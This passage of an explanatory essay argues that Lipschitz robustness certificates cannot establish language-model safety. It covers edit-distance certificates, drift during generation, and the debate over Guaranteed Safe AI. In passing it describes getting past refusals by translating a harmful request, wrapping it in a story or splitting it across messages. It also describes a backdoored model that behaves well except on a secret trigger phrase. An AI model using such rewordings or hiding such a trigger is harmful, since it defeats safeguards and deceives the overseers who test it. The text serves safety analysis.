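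Even the bound of 10 may allow a large change in a single token's score, because it measures vectors by their root mean square (RMS), which averages over entries. If the scores for the next token are also measured this way, and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens as in GPT-2, the bound allows an input change with an RMS of 0.01 to change the scores by an RMS of 0.1. If only one token's score changed, it could move by 0.1 · √50,000 ≈ 22. Real word substitutions also change the input by far more than 0.01. For example, two perpendicular token vectors with the maximum permitted RMS of 1 are √2 ≈ 1.4 apart.

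On a much easier task, Newhouse and colleagues did get a good model with a small bound. Their 2-million-parameter transformer, trained on Shakespeare, had a bound below 2 and an accuracy of 60%. Its loss was lower than that of a larger published baseline, although they caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. They note as a limitation that the bound grows rapidly with depth, and suggest that progress may need a different architecture or something other than a global Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

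### Edits, rewordings and harmful goals

Users of a text model can only enter whole tokens, and a vector that differs slightly from a token's vector usually corresponds to no text. If a guarantee about small changes to token vectors has a radius smaller than the distance between the two closest token vectors, it covers no change that a user could type.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) used the Levenshtein distance, which suits text better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. According to Brau and colleagues, the method extends this distance so that each layer has a Lipschitz bound with respect to it. One run of the classifier then gives a certified radius, measured in edits. This is useful against misspellings, such as when someone alters a few characters to get a message past a spam filter.

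A global certificate based on edit distance doesn't account for meaning. "Do not open the valve" and "Do now open the valve" are one character apart, and a system that treats them alike is dangerous. Conversely, someone whose harmful request was refused can translate it, put it into a story or spread it over several messages, and the new text may be hundreds of edits away from the original. To cover such rewordings, we would need a distance that is small whenever two prompts ask for the same thing. Computing that distance requires judging what a prompt asks for, which is a large part of the problem the certificate was meant to solve.

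Stable scores don't guarantee stable text either. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a perturbation changes the probabilities so little that we can couple the original and perturbed runs to produce the same token with probability 99.9% at each step, as long as they have agreed so far. Over 1,000 tokens, this only guarantees identical texts with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. After the first difference, the inputs also differ in their generated tokens, so the original bound on the perturbation no longer applies.

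A system with a harmful goal can satisfy any of these guarantees. A controller that always issues the same destructive command has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and is globally robust at every radius. A model that behaves well except when a prompt contains a secret phrase can also be stable around every ordinary prompt, if prompts containing the phrase are far enough from ordinary ones. Lipschitz bounds limit how much behaviour varies between nearby inputs, but they don't rule out harmful behaviour.

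### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees that do cover what a system does. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. Its co-authors include Szegedy, who described adversarial examples in 2013, and Barrett, who worked on an early definition of global robustness. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that tests can't cover every situation in which a powerful system will act, and that other safety-critical industries already demand quantitative evidence.

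The docking proof has this structure on a small scale. Its world model is the equations of motion with a 5% uncertainty in thrust, its specification is a limit on the gain, and its verifier is a matrix inequality. A Lipschitz bound is part of the verifier and cannot show whether the equations are right. If a thruster loses 20% of its power, which is more than the model allows, the proof no longer applies.

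Critics focus on this dependence. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that a proof applies to a model, not the world itself, and that we have no sufficiently accurate models for the threats people worry about most, such as engineered pathogens. Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replied with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that the guarantees hold only relative to a world model but argues that they are still worth having. Both positions fit the evidence from control engineering, where such proofs are useful because the equations are accurate. We don't yet know how far beyond machines with known physics we can build accurate enough models, and better Lipschitz bounds won't answer that question.

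Newhouse and colleagues also mention a possible application of Lipschitz certificates that doesn't involve a model of the physical world. This is debate, a protocol in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. In the version they cite (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), the Lipschitz constant describes how strongly the result of a computation depends on the judge's answers. Bounding that constant is a different task from bounding how strongly a language model's output depends on its prompt.

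For now, a frontier developer could hardly base a system card or safety case for a language model on a global Lipschitz bound. Even a model a tiny fraction of the size of current systems had a bound far too large to use when it reached ordinary accuracy. System cards instead report capability tests, attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and how well safeguards work. This evidence can address rewordings and goals, which a small-norm certificate can't, but it covers only the cases that somebody tried. A Lipschitz certificate could still support one part of a safety case, for example if the system includes a small network that controls a motor and an engineer can bound the sensor errors.
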